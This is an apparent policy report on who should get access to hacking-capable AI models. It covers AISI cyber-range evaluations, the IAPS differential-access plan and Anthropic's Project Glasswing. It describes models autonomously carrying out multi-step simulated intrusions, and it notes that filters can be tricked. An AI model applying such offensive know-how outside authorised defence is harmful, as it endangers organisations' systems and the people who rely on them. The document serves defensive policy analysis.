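# Who should get AI models that can hack: managed access and the promotion of cyber defence

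## What cyber-capable models can do and what the dispute is about

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against intruders. Much of it concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner does not want. Skilled people have long needed days or weeks to find a serious vulnerability and work out how to use it. General-purpose AI models, the same ones that write essays and computer code, can now do a good part of this work. Some, called cyber-capable models, can find vulnerabilities, write the code that attacks them and carry an intrusion through many steps with little human help.

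The companies that build the strongest cyber-capable models, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, have limited access to them. Anthropic gave one to a small group of chosen organisations, OpenAI set up checks for users who want its less restricted versions, and governments have begun to take an interest in who gets access. People who agree that these models are dangerous in the wrong hands still disagree about who should have them, how long everyone else should wait, and whether restricting access achieves much if nobody helps defenders use the time.

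### From flaw to repair

A vulnerability usually starts as a programmer's mistake, such as a login page that doesn't check the length of a username. It can go unnoticed for years before someone finds it and writes an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. An attacker keeps the flaw secret and uses the exploit. A defender reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details only after an agreed period, which is called coordinated disclosure.

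The report goes to a software company or to the maintainer of an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and reuse. A maintainer is the person, often a volunteer, responsible for the project. The recipient has to confirm that the flaw is real, rank it against other pending work, and write, test and release a patch that removes it. Every organisation running the software then has to install the patch, and remains exposed until it does. Releasing the patch may even increase that exposure, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. Remediation means this whole process, from a confirmed vulnerability to protected systems.

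The later steps are slow for good reasons. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), an essay by two policy researchers, points out that a software change can break the systems it is meant to protect, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Developers therefore test changes, and administrators downstream test them again while trying to keep their services running. Ee and Kraprayoon judge that AI has so far sped up discovery much more than patching. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation of experts on US policy, gives a reason to expect this. Finding flaws and writing exploits can easily be compressed into fewer steps and less time, but checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining live systems are harder to speed up because that work has to fit into complicated organisations.

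Discovery and exploitation are also the tasks for which attackers and defenders need the same skill. A defender writes an exploit to prove that a reported flaw is real, and runs it again to check that the patch works. Nobody has a way to train a model to find flaws only for the software's owners. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an example from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra. Within 12 hours, the model produced a working exploit against a hardened operating-system kernel. The exploit gives a user already on the machine privileges they should not have. A criminal could have used it to start a break-in. OpenAI instead requested vulnerability reports and patches, disclosed the findings, and withheld the product names while affected systems might still be unpatched.

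In testimony to the US Congress titled *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the head of an industry body for AI developers, uses the term "friendly attackers" for models that search for flaws so that defenders can fix them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the strongest models, spent two weeks using a range of models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real ones. Defenders can also use AI to detect and investigate threats and to automate the response, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security authority. A model that is good at sorting security alerts is of little use to an attacker, so the overlap between attack and defence is greatest at the start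 of the life cycle, when defenders look for flaws, and shrinks in the later stages of detection and response.

### One open flaw, many closed ones

Suppose a small company has 50 machines that anyone on the internet can reach, and that on a given day each has a 2 per cent chance of carrying a flaw that an attacker could use. The chance that all 50 are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36 per cent, so an attacker able to try every machine has about a 64 per cent chance of finding a way in. If the company cuts the risk per machine to 0.5 per cent, the attacker's chance is still about 22 per cent. The figures are invented, and real machines are not independent (fifty that run the same program share its flaws), but they show why the National Academies describe defenders as having to protect every asset at all times while attackers need to succeed only once. Cheap automation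 removes much of the time an attacker once needed to try all 50 machines.

The same multiplication can favour the defender. An intruder usually needs to get beyond the first machine he breaks into, and reaching the customer database, for example, may take ten more steps. If the company has a one in ten chance of catching him at each step, he gets there unnoticed about 35 per cent of the time, but if the chance is one in four, that falls to about 6 per cent.

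*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) includes both arguments, one under the heading that attackers need only one success and the other under the heading that they must penetrate all defences. Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, added 48 propositions by other scholars about the character of cyber conflict, and considered how AI might change each. He concluded that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer".

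Part of the trouble is the term "offence-defence balance", which scholars of international relations devised in the 1970s to judge how likely states were to attack one another. In cyber conflict, people use it for the likelihood of attack, what each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce, and even the inconvenience of remembering passwords, and a technology can move these in different directions. A state with its own hacking teams also gains something different from AI than a teenager does, and a bank with security staff on shift around the clock is a different target from a small water company. Lohn therefore thinks it more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance, and how policy could push it towards defence, than to ask which side is ahead. He calls his assessments preliminary, and he made them before the models described below existed.

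The National Academies expect attackers to have the advantage in the near term. Over a longer period, they think defenders could come out ahead, because defenders can see inside their own networks and could have AI inspect and repair them continuously, which outsiders would struggle to match. That outcome depends on investment that has not yet been made.

### What the models can do

AISI has measured AI models' cyber skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

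Exercises of this kind test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion combines many. AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, called "The Last Ones". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the design. The model has to copy sensitive data out of a company's protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Along the way it must survey the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and other credentials, move from machine to machine and take unfamiliar programs apart to see how they work. The model gets a standard kit of hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that the task would take a human 20 hours.

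In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. The improvement is more believable because the later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing "The Last Ones" in full, so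 that range could measure little further improvement.

AISI tracks the pace of change with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's main series uses a reliability of 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend or a single jump.

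These numbers are rough. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer measure the model's limit. AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, which understates what they can do. Lyptus Research made a separate estimate with ten security professionals, counting a task as within reach at 50 per cent reliability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's result as a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two groups differ on the rate, but both find doubling times of months and faster progress recently.

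Meserole told Congress that none of this was a sudden jump. In early 2025 researchers forecast that models would score 87 per cent on a well-known software engineering test by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 at the start of the year, and Mythos scored 93. AI systems had also been finding previously unknown flaws in real software since 2024. Meserole is right that policymakers had fair warning. The test scores are weaker evidence against a jump, because a test capped at 100 per cent cannot show one, and AISI's measure, which has more room, did show models departing from the earlier trend. His organisation also represents the companies that make the models.

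The newest result is harder to describe as routine. On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test on a range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The older range, "The Last Ones", contains a route that its designers planted. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has no such route and has stronger security controls. The model starts without any login and has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost mastered the older range in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's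 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Neither range has anyone trying to stop the intruder. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to watch or respond. In terms of the ten-step example above, AISI has set the defenders' chance of noticing close to zero, which removes the part of the calculation that favours them. The results show that a model can find and follow an attack path to its end, but not how often it would succeed against defenders who are looking for intruders, or whether it could work quietly enough to avoid them.

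Help Net Security lists other limits of Zero Energy. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because the feature ran badly in the simulation, and the network had no cloud services or real users. An error in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without the hacking that should have been required. But the network also lacked the old, neglected equipment that makes real networks easier to enter, which made the test harder. AISI regards the scores as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guide might improve them.

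The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Socket notes that Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

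Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he called it "perhaps likely" that these models could break into some British companies without human help, because security at many of them is weak in his agency's experience. If he is right, the danger is greatest for organisations with few defences and nobody monitoring their systems.

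### Four positions on access

People arguing about such models tend to conflate several questions: who gets the model, when they get it, who decides, and what help comes with it. They hold four positions, which do not all address the same questions.

| Position | Who gets the model | When | Who decides | What help comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow managed access | A small group of chosen organisations | Before everyone else | The developer or a government, case by case | None necessarily |
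| Wide managed access | Anyone who passes a check, with stronger versions for stricter checks | On passing the check | The developer or a government, by general rules | None necessarily |
| Open release | Anyone | The same day for attackers and defenders | The developer, when it releases the model | None |
| Promoted access | Defenders, with priority for those who matter most or can do least alone | Before attackers catch up, if it works | Whoever organises and pays for the help | Tools, money, staff and training |

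Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the standard example of narrow managed access, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is the standard example of wide access. Both programmes restrict access to the model, but the companies differ over how many people a developer can safely verify.

Open release can mean offering a model as a public service or publishing its weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. A developer that offers a public service can still refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model, but one that publishes the weights permanently gives up that control. A single model can also fall under two positions at once. The public versions of OpenAI's models have guardrails against cyberattacks, while verified defenders can apply for versions with fewer. The dispute is therefore often more about the guardrails than about the model.

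The case for managed access is that defenders who get a model first can find and patch flaws before attackers get an equivalent. Researchers call the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, acknowledge that it delays the benefits of new models, makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. These drawbacks make up much of the argument for open release. The argument against open release is that a new exploit can be in use on the day the model comes out, while the patch may take weeks to reach the machines that need it.

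Restrictions on access are also unlikely to last. RUSI, a British defence institute, thinks the kind of capability found in Mythos and its rivals is likely to spread, and the National Academies expect limits on access to be incomplete and temporary. If they are right, the choice among the first three positions mostly determines how much time defenders get to prepare.

Promoted access is about what happens in that time. It is compatible with any of the other three, not just open release. A government could pay engineers to install AI tools in hospitals whether the model behind them was secret, licensed or free to download. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, for example, recommends that the US executive branch work with companies to identify, rank and patch vulnerabilities.

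Ee and Kraprayoon base their case for actively supporting defenders on two claims. The first is that managed access can complement this support but cannot replace it. This claim would look wrong if organisations given only a model fixed flaws, and got the patches installed, about as fast as they found them. The second is that the unaided spread of AI, through competition, falling prices and copying, will not protect society adequately. Evidence against it would be that hospitals and water companies had become safer simply because the products they already buy had improved.

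## The 2025 proposal to give defenders an advantage

In May 2025, almost a year before Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated intrusion, *Asymmetry by Design* set out how a developer might give defenders the first use of such a model. Shaun Ee, who later co-wrote *Beyond Glasswing*, wrote it with colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They call the strategy differential access, which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

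Ee and colleagues thought that developers deciding whether to release a capability considered what a criminal might do with it, but seldom whether a software company or a grid operator could use it safely. As a result, some defenders went without useful tools. Attackers would probably get such tools before long, since they could download an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best ones, steal a better one or, as Chinese intelligence might, build their own.

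### Three approaches

The plan gives developers three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Drawbacks that Ee and colleagues concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those that open-weight models already have | Everyone, or as many defenders as possible | Little oversight, and criminals can use the same tools |
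| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Vetted users, with more freedom for those the developer trusts most | Expensive to run, slow for legitimate users, and likely to favour rich organisations |
| Deny by Default | Capabilities that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state, or make existing defences useless | A select few | Unprepared defenders, less innovation and a wider gap between rich and poor organisations |

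Promote Access combines open release with active help for defenders, such as early trials, discounts and technical support. Manage Access also includes some of that help, and Deny by Default includes a little. The approaches differ mainly in how many people can use the model and what checks they have to pass.

Under Manage Access, a developer might sort its users into tiers. Makers of operating systems and security products would get the full model with minimal safeguards, and could use it to automate operations that look clearly malicious. A small security firm or an independent researcher could have the model write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but not plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version, which would refuse both requests.

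In the most extreme form of Deny by Default, only the developer and governments would have the model. Ee and colleagues still want some defenders to benefit from it, because restricting one model does not restrict the others. If a hostile state builds its own model or steals the restricted one, defenders will face kinds of attack they have never been able to practise against. Ee and colleagues call this growing exposure "offensive overhang".

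The owner of a model could reduce the overhang without handing the model over by selling its work as a service. The owner would run the model against a client's systems, imitating an attack by a foreign state, and tell the client how the model got in. The client would have to trust the owner a lot, especially if the owner were a government that might prefer to keep a useful flaw secret. Ee and colleagues mention EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency used from at least 2012 until its disclosure in 2017. A private company would have less reason to keep flaws secret but would need to cover its costs, and the price could exclude the organisations that most need the service.

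### How a developer is meant to choose

The plan has six steps. The developer assesses the model, sets a goal, selects defenders who can achieve it, chooses one of the three approaches, and works out the organisational policies and technical controls.

For the assessment, Ee and colleagues borrow a scale from AISI that runs from 0, for no cybersecurity skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. Level 2 corresponds to an apprentice with one to three years' experience, and level 4 to an expert. The developer scores each skill separately and rates the model by its highest score. This rating is a substitute for measuring risk, which would require knowing what attacks would cost, who would want to carry them out and how much damage they would do. Ee and colleagues accept that nobody has done enough work on these questions.

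A model's level can also rise after its release, because other people can give it better tools and instructions for far less money than it takes to train a new model. Researchers used better prompts and standard software tools to raise the success rate on one set of capture-the-flag exercises from a previous best of 72 per cent to 95 per cent. The developer therefore has to judge what other people could get the model to do, as well as what it did in the laboratory.

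To select defenders, the developer looks at their criticality, or how much damage would follow if an attacker got into their systems, and their maturity, or how well they can secure and use the model. *Asymmetry by Design* names three groups:

- Keystone defenders are high on both, such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services or a national cyber agency.
- Low-maturity critical actors are organisations such as power companies, which matter a great deal but lack the staff to adopt AI.
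- Force multipliers are independent researchers, universities and others who matter less individually but can find flaws that affect everyone.

Keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors have first priority for access. Researchers come next, and would be among the first to lose access if the model became more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

Ee and colleagues strongly recommend giving advanced capabilities only to organisations with reasonable security and the capacity to use them. This is a problem for the power company, because many low-maturity organisations would fail that test. They propose giving the model to the companies that sell these organisations equipment, software and monitoring. A monitoring firm with several hundred customers can protect them all without any of them having to learn to use the model.

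A model that finds software flaws may not be what the power company needs most. Ee and colleagues looked at five well-known attacks or campaigns against infrastructure and found that incorrectly configured systems were the main weakness in all of them. In 2021, for example, intruders got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, through a remote-access service that didn't require a second proof of identity, which no patch would have prevented. Five chosen cases can't show how common the problem is, but they are why the plan recommends tools that check settings and track which devices are on a network.

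Ee and colleagues say that access alone is not enough for many infrastructure operators, even with the right tool. They suggest that developers give security vendors early access while governments provide replicas of control systems for testing and rules that permit trials. In IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, Covino and Ee add grants, training, free tools and direct government services. The original plan was written for developers, who have little commercial reason to train staff at a small utility. Before any developer tried the plan, its designers had already assigned much of the work to others.

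The organisational policies cover a model's whole life. Before release, for example, developers could agree to give major software makers 90 days to search their own products for flaws. After release, they could reserve computing capacity for important defenders or charge them less.

The developer then uses technical controls to enforce the policy, checking who the users are, limiting what they can ask for and monitoring for misuse. An automated filter might block requests for exploits unless the user has permission. People can trick such filters, so a smaller model trained only for defensive tasks might be safer. Nobody yet knows whether such a model could be both harmless enough and useful enough. Monitoring a security firm's requests may reveal its clients' weaknesses to the developer. Customers may therefore prefer a developer that keeps fewer records, which gives competing developers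 a reason to monitor less closely.

### The rapid response force

Ee and colleagues end with four sample schemes. The "rapid response force of keystone defenders" is the closest to what happened later. Developers would bring together a small group of trusted organisations, such as Apple and CrowdStrike, and let them experiment with the newest models. Government bodies and non-profits such as the Linux Foundation could take part. The scheme belongs under Manage Access, and its members would use the models directly.

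The members' main task would be to find and remove flaws in their own products before release, so that they would not have to patch them later. Patching software already in use takes weeks or months at best, and AI was likely to shorten the time attackers needed to exploit a flaw. Members would also use AI to detect intruders in their own networks, because someone who breaks into a company like CrowdStrike may be able to reach its customers' systems.

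Competitors would need some protection to work together like this. Ee and colleagues suggest public funding, ways to keep trade secrets from other members, and limited immunity from competition law. Governments would have to draft that immunity carefully to avoid favouring the largest companies. Ee and colleagues also suggest removing skills unrelated to cybersecurity from the model, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, in case a member's employee misuses it.

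Like this scheme, Anthropic's later Project Glasswing chose a small group of important organisations. Searching products for flaws before release does not protect the software already running in hospitals, factories and homes.

### Applying the plan to memory errors

Suppose a developer finds that its new model is unusually good at spotting memory errors. In languages such as C, the programmer must keep a program within the memory it has reserved for each piece of data. If the program copies a 300-character name into a space for 200, the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next, and an attacker who chooses them carefully may be able to run their own commands. Many widely used open-source libraries, which other programs rely on for code, are written in C.

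Testers give the model a 4 for finding vulnerabilities and a 2 for staying hidden in a network, so its overall level is 4. IAPS reserves Deny by Default for levels 5 and 6, the abilities of a nation state. Level 4 therefore seems to fall under Manage Access, although the plan has no fixed boundary between Promote Access and Manage Access. The developer also has to consider whether the model could reach level 5 if someone connected it to an exploit-writing program. Two careful developers could disagree about that and choose different approaches for the same model.

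"Making open-source software safer" is too vague a goal to help a developer choose who gets access. Removing memory errors from the 50 most widely used C libraries within six months is a better goal, because the developer can then select the libraries' maintainers and researchers who know the code. But the developer has to decide when an error counts as removed. If it counts errors as soon as they are reported, the programme may look successful while the maintainers fall further behind on fixing them. If it waits until patches are installed, success depends on thousands of organisations that it has never dealt with.

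One of the 50 libraries has a single volunteer maintainer. His role is highly critical, but he has no security certificate, no compliance department and nobody to supervise his use of the model. He is a poor candidate for access under the plan's criteria, even though he has to approve the patch. The developer could instead give the model to a large company that sends him finished patches, but he would still have to check them in his spare time.

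Technical controls involve a similar trade-off. The developer could let the tool describe each error and propose a patch, but not provide a working exploit. A thief who stole a maintainer's account would then gain less, but the maintainer would find it harder to tell which of his 40 new reports describes a serious danger, because an exploit is the best evidence of that.

The developer also has to decide when to release the model to everyone else. If half the errors remain after 90 days, the developer can extend the wait and leave other defenders without the model, or release it and give attackers a way to find the remaining errors. Ee and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing who has access, but they give no rule for this choice. They also suggest that an independent body could vet applicants, partly because some would be the developer's competitors.

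### The adaptation buffer

The 90 days are useful only if attackers can't get an equally good model in the meantime. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this kind of interval an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wrote that the buffer can begin once researchers can clearly forecast that a capability is coming, whereas the notes to a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, date it from the capability's first demonstration.

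Toner argued against trying to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely. The best model at any moment is expensive to build, and governments can watch the few companies able to build it. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid, becomes cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. Real nuclear controls have needed a treaty, an inspectorate and decades of diplomacy. They were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

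Toner therefore recommends using the delay instead of trying to make it permanent. Modest restrictions can make it end later, and better forecasting can make it start earlier. During the delay, governments could teach infrastructure operators about the coming attacks, encourage companies to build the newest AI abilities into widely sold security products, and plan for recovery from a major attack. She says she is no expert in cybersecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

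The reasoning is older than the term. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapted it from a 2020 paper on data efficiency by Tucker and colleagues. They describe a model's performance, *p*, with a simple formula:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on computing for training, *f*ₕ converts money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Both conversions improve as chips and algorithms get better, so the same performance costs less each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. As a result, smaller developers reach last year's abilities while the biggest spenders reach new ones.

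By their figures, the computation that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would halve the cost of reaching that score about every six and a half months, and cut a $1,000 training run to about $6 in four years. The actual cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

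If hacking ability became cheaper at the same rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could match a given ability about 22 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth could match it after about three and a half years. That is a large assumption, because image recognition is a much narrower skill. But the calculation does show why a richer leader doesn't mean a longer buffer. If the leader doubles its spending after reaching the ability, its next model will be better, but its rivals will still match the old one on the same date.

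Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) considered how to use the time in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They distinguish controlling which AI abilities people can get from reducing the harm once people have them, much as climate policy distinguishes cutting emissions from building flood defences. For an attack on infrastructure, adaptation can mean making the attack harder to attempt, stopping it from succeeding or limiting the damage. Patching can stop an attack, but the paper also includes backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Those measures would help even if the attacker used a flaw no defender had found.

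### Whether the buffer can be relied on

The argument holds only if the leading developer reaches a dangerous capability first, others take time to follow, and defenders can use that time.

AISI's tests support the idea that leading developers reach new capabilities first, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to complete its simulated intrusions. But the leader also has to notice what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available, when there is no buffer left. The buffer could also disappear if, as Toner worries, a new method suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The jump from 72 to 95 per cent on the capture-the-flag exercises, which came without any new model, was a small example.

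The lag depends on more than the cost of training. Leaders can lengthen it by keeping their algorithms and custom chips to themselves, but it ends immediately if a company publishes a model's weights, and theft can end it just as quickly. In 2023 Meta tried managed access with light checks, giving its Llama model to researchers who requested it, but someone leaked it online within a week, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Measurements of how far open-weight models trail the leaders are therefore better evidence about the buffer than the training-cost model alone.

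The weakest premise is that defenders can use the lag. Pilz and colleagues give the best reason for optimism: the leader's next model may find flaws before criminals can exploit them with older models. They also warn that this advantage shrinks if models approach the point where better performance makes little practical difference, and that some kinds of attack may be hard to stop even with a superior model. They add that developers may not build the defences unless governments pay for them, and that defensive systems may need legal permission to operate inside sensitive networks.

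Institutions can also be slow when the danger is obvious. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood the harm. They blame such delays on poor shared understanding, weak institutions and the difficulty of international coordination, and a better AI model removes none of these problems. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent serious damage. A one-year buffer could be ample for a company that controls its own code and updates its customers' software automatically, but nearly useless for a utility that has to replace old equipment.

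### What the delay costs

Supporters of differential access are fairly open about its drawbacks. The most direct is that it delays useful work. *Asymmetry by Design* estimates that there may be tens of thousands of skilled independent researchers who look for flaws. Blocking their requests for exploits slows them down, even if each would have passed a background check. Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that restrictions in general obstruct good uses along with bad ones.

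Making defenders wait for access does more harm once an attacker has a comparable model. Until then, defenders without access miss an opportunity but face no new threat. After that, each day they wait exposes them to attacks they can't practise against. The developer may not know when this change has happened, since a state that steals or builds a model has no reason to announce it.

Restricted access also means less outside scrutiny. Security researchers have traditionally favoured openness because more people looking at a system can find more of its faults, and some of the best work comes from people without institutional backing. If only chosen partners can use a model, few outsiders can check whether it is as dangerous as its developer says or whether the restrictions make sense. Ee and colleagues ask developers to explain how they choose partners, but an explanation is a poor substitute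 for independent testing. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlled access for independent researchers, which would help if developers didn't select only researchers friendly to them.

The remaining drawback is a divide between organisations with access and those without. The chosen companies get better security and early experience with the technology, which may also help them commercially, and Ee and colleagues expect objections under competition law. The companies also become more attractive targets, since breaking into one could give an attacker the model. Schools, water utilities and hospitals are already attacked often and have little money for security, and the plan mostly helps them through their suppliers. If a hospital's supplier is outside the programme, or the hospital never installs the supplier's patch, the hospital waits for the model without benefiting from the delay.

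## Project Glasswing: a powerful model for a chosen few

*Asymmetry by Design* proposed a rapid response force of trusted companies. Eleven months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched a very similar arrangement called Project Glasswing. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it did not plan to release the model to the public, and gave it to a group of organisations whose software many people depend on.

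### The launch

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Ee and colleagues had suggested three of them (Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation) a year earlier. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

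Anthropic attributed the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to its general ability to write and reason about code. In the weeks before the launch, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many products use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

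Anthropic expected other developers to have such models soon, and did not expect all of them to be careful. A draft blog post that leaked before the launch, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, warned of a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic also had no safeguards it trusted to stop Mythos Preview from helping criminals. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model, and to let a limited number of defenders use Mythos Preview in the meantime.

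Members got financial support as well as access, mostly as free use of the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source organisations, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Direct donations were therefore about 3 per cent of the total. Credits can pay for finding a flaw and drafting a patch, but they can't pay the person who has to check it.

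### Who got in next

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. The new group had more companies from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with few members in the first group. Many of the newcomers were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. India had no members at first, and its software trade body, Nasscom, reportedly asked Anthropic to include Indian companies because they maintain code used worldwide. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the June expansion reached India, though Anthropic did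 not name the recipients.

Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it does not explain how Anthropic made these estimates. This criterion is close to what Ee and colleagues call criticality, measured by the number of people at risk.

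An attack on a hospital that treats 400,000 people a year could kill patients, but it would affect far fewer people than the test's threshold of 100 million. A company whose record-keeping software runs in a thousand such hospitals might well pass. The test favours suppliers, which makes sense if their patches reach the hospitals, but it doesn't address weaknesses that belong to a hospital alone, such as a remote login that requires only a password.

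Newcomers also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get the model. Anthropic did not list these in June, but it has since published the conditions for its most trusted users. Their staff must log in with credentials that a fake website can't steal, on devices the organisation manages, through a network that restricts outgoing traffic, and the organisation must carry out background checks. A large bank probably does most of this already, but a water company with two IT staff probably doesn't. IAPS's plan had the same difficulty with power companies.

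### What the partners reported

Anthropic published a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that after one month most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, and that the total was above 10,000. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many of the world's websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

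The 10,000 findings probably came from the partners alone, although Anthropic credited them in one place to the partners and in another to itself and the partners together. Anthropic had been scanning open-source software itself, and the model had rated about 6,200 of the findings from that work high or critical. If the 10,000 included those, the partners might have found only about 4,000, or 80 each, which does not fit with most partners having found hundreds.

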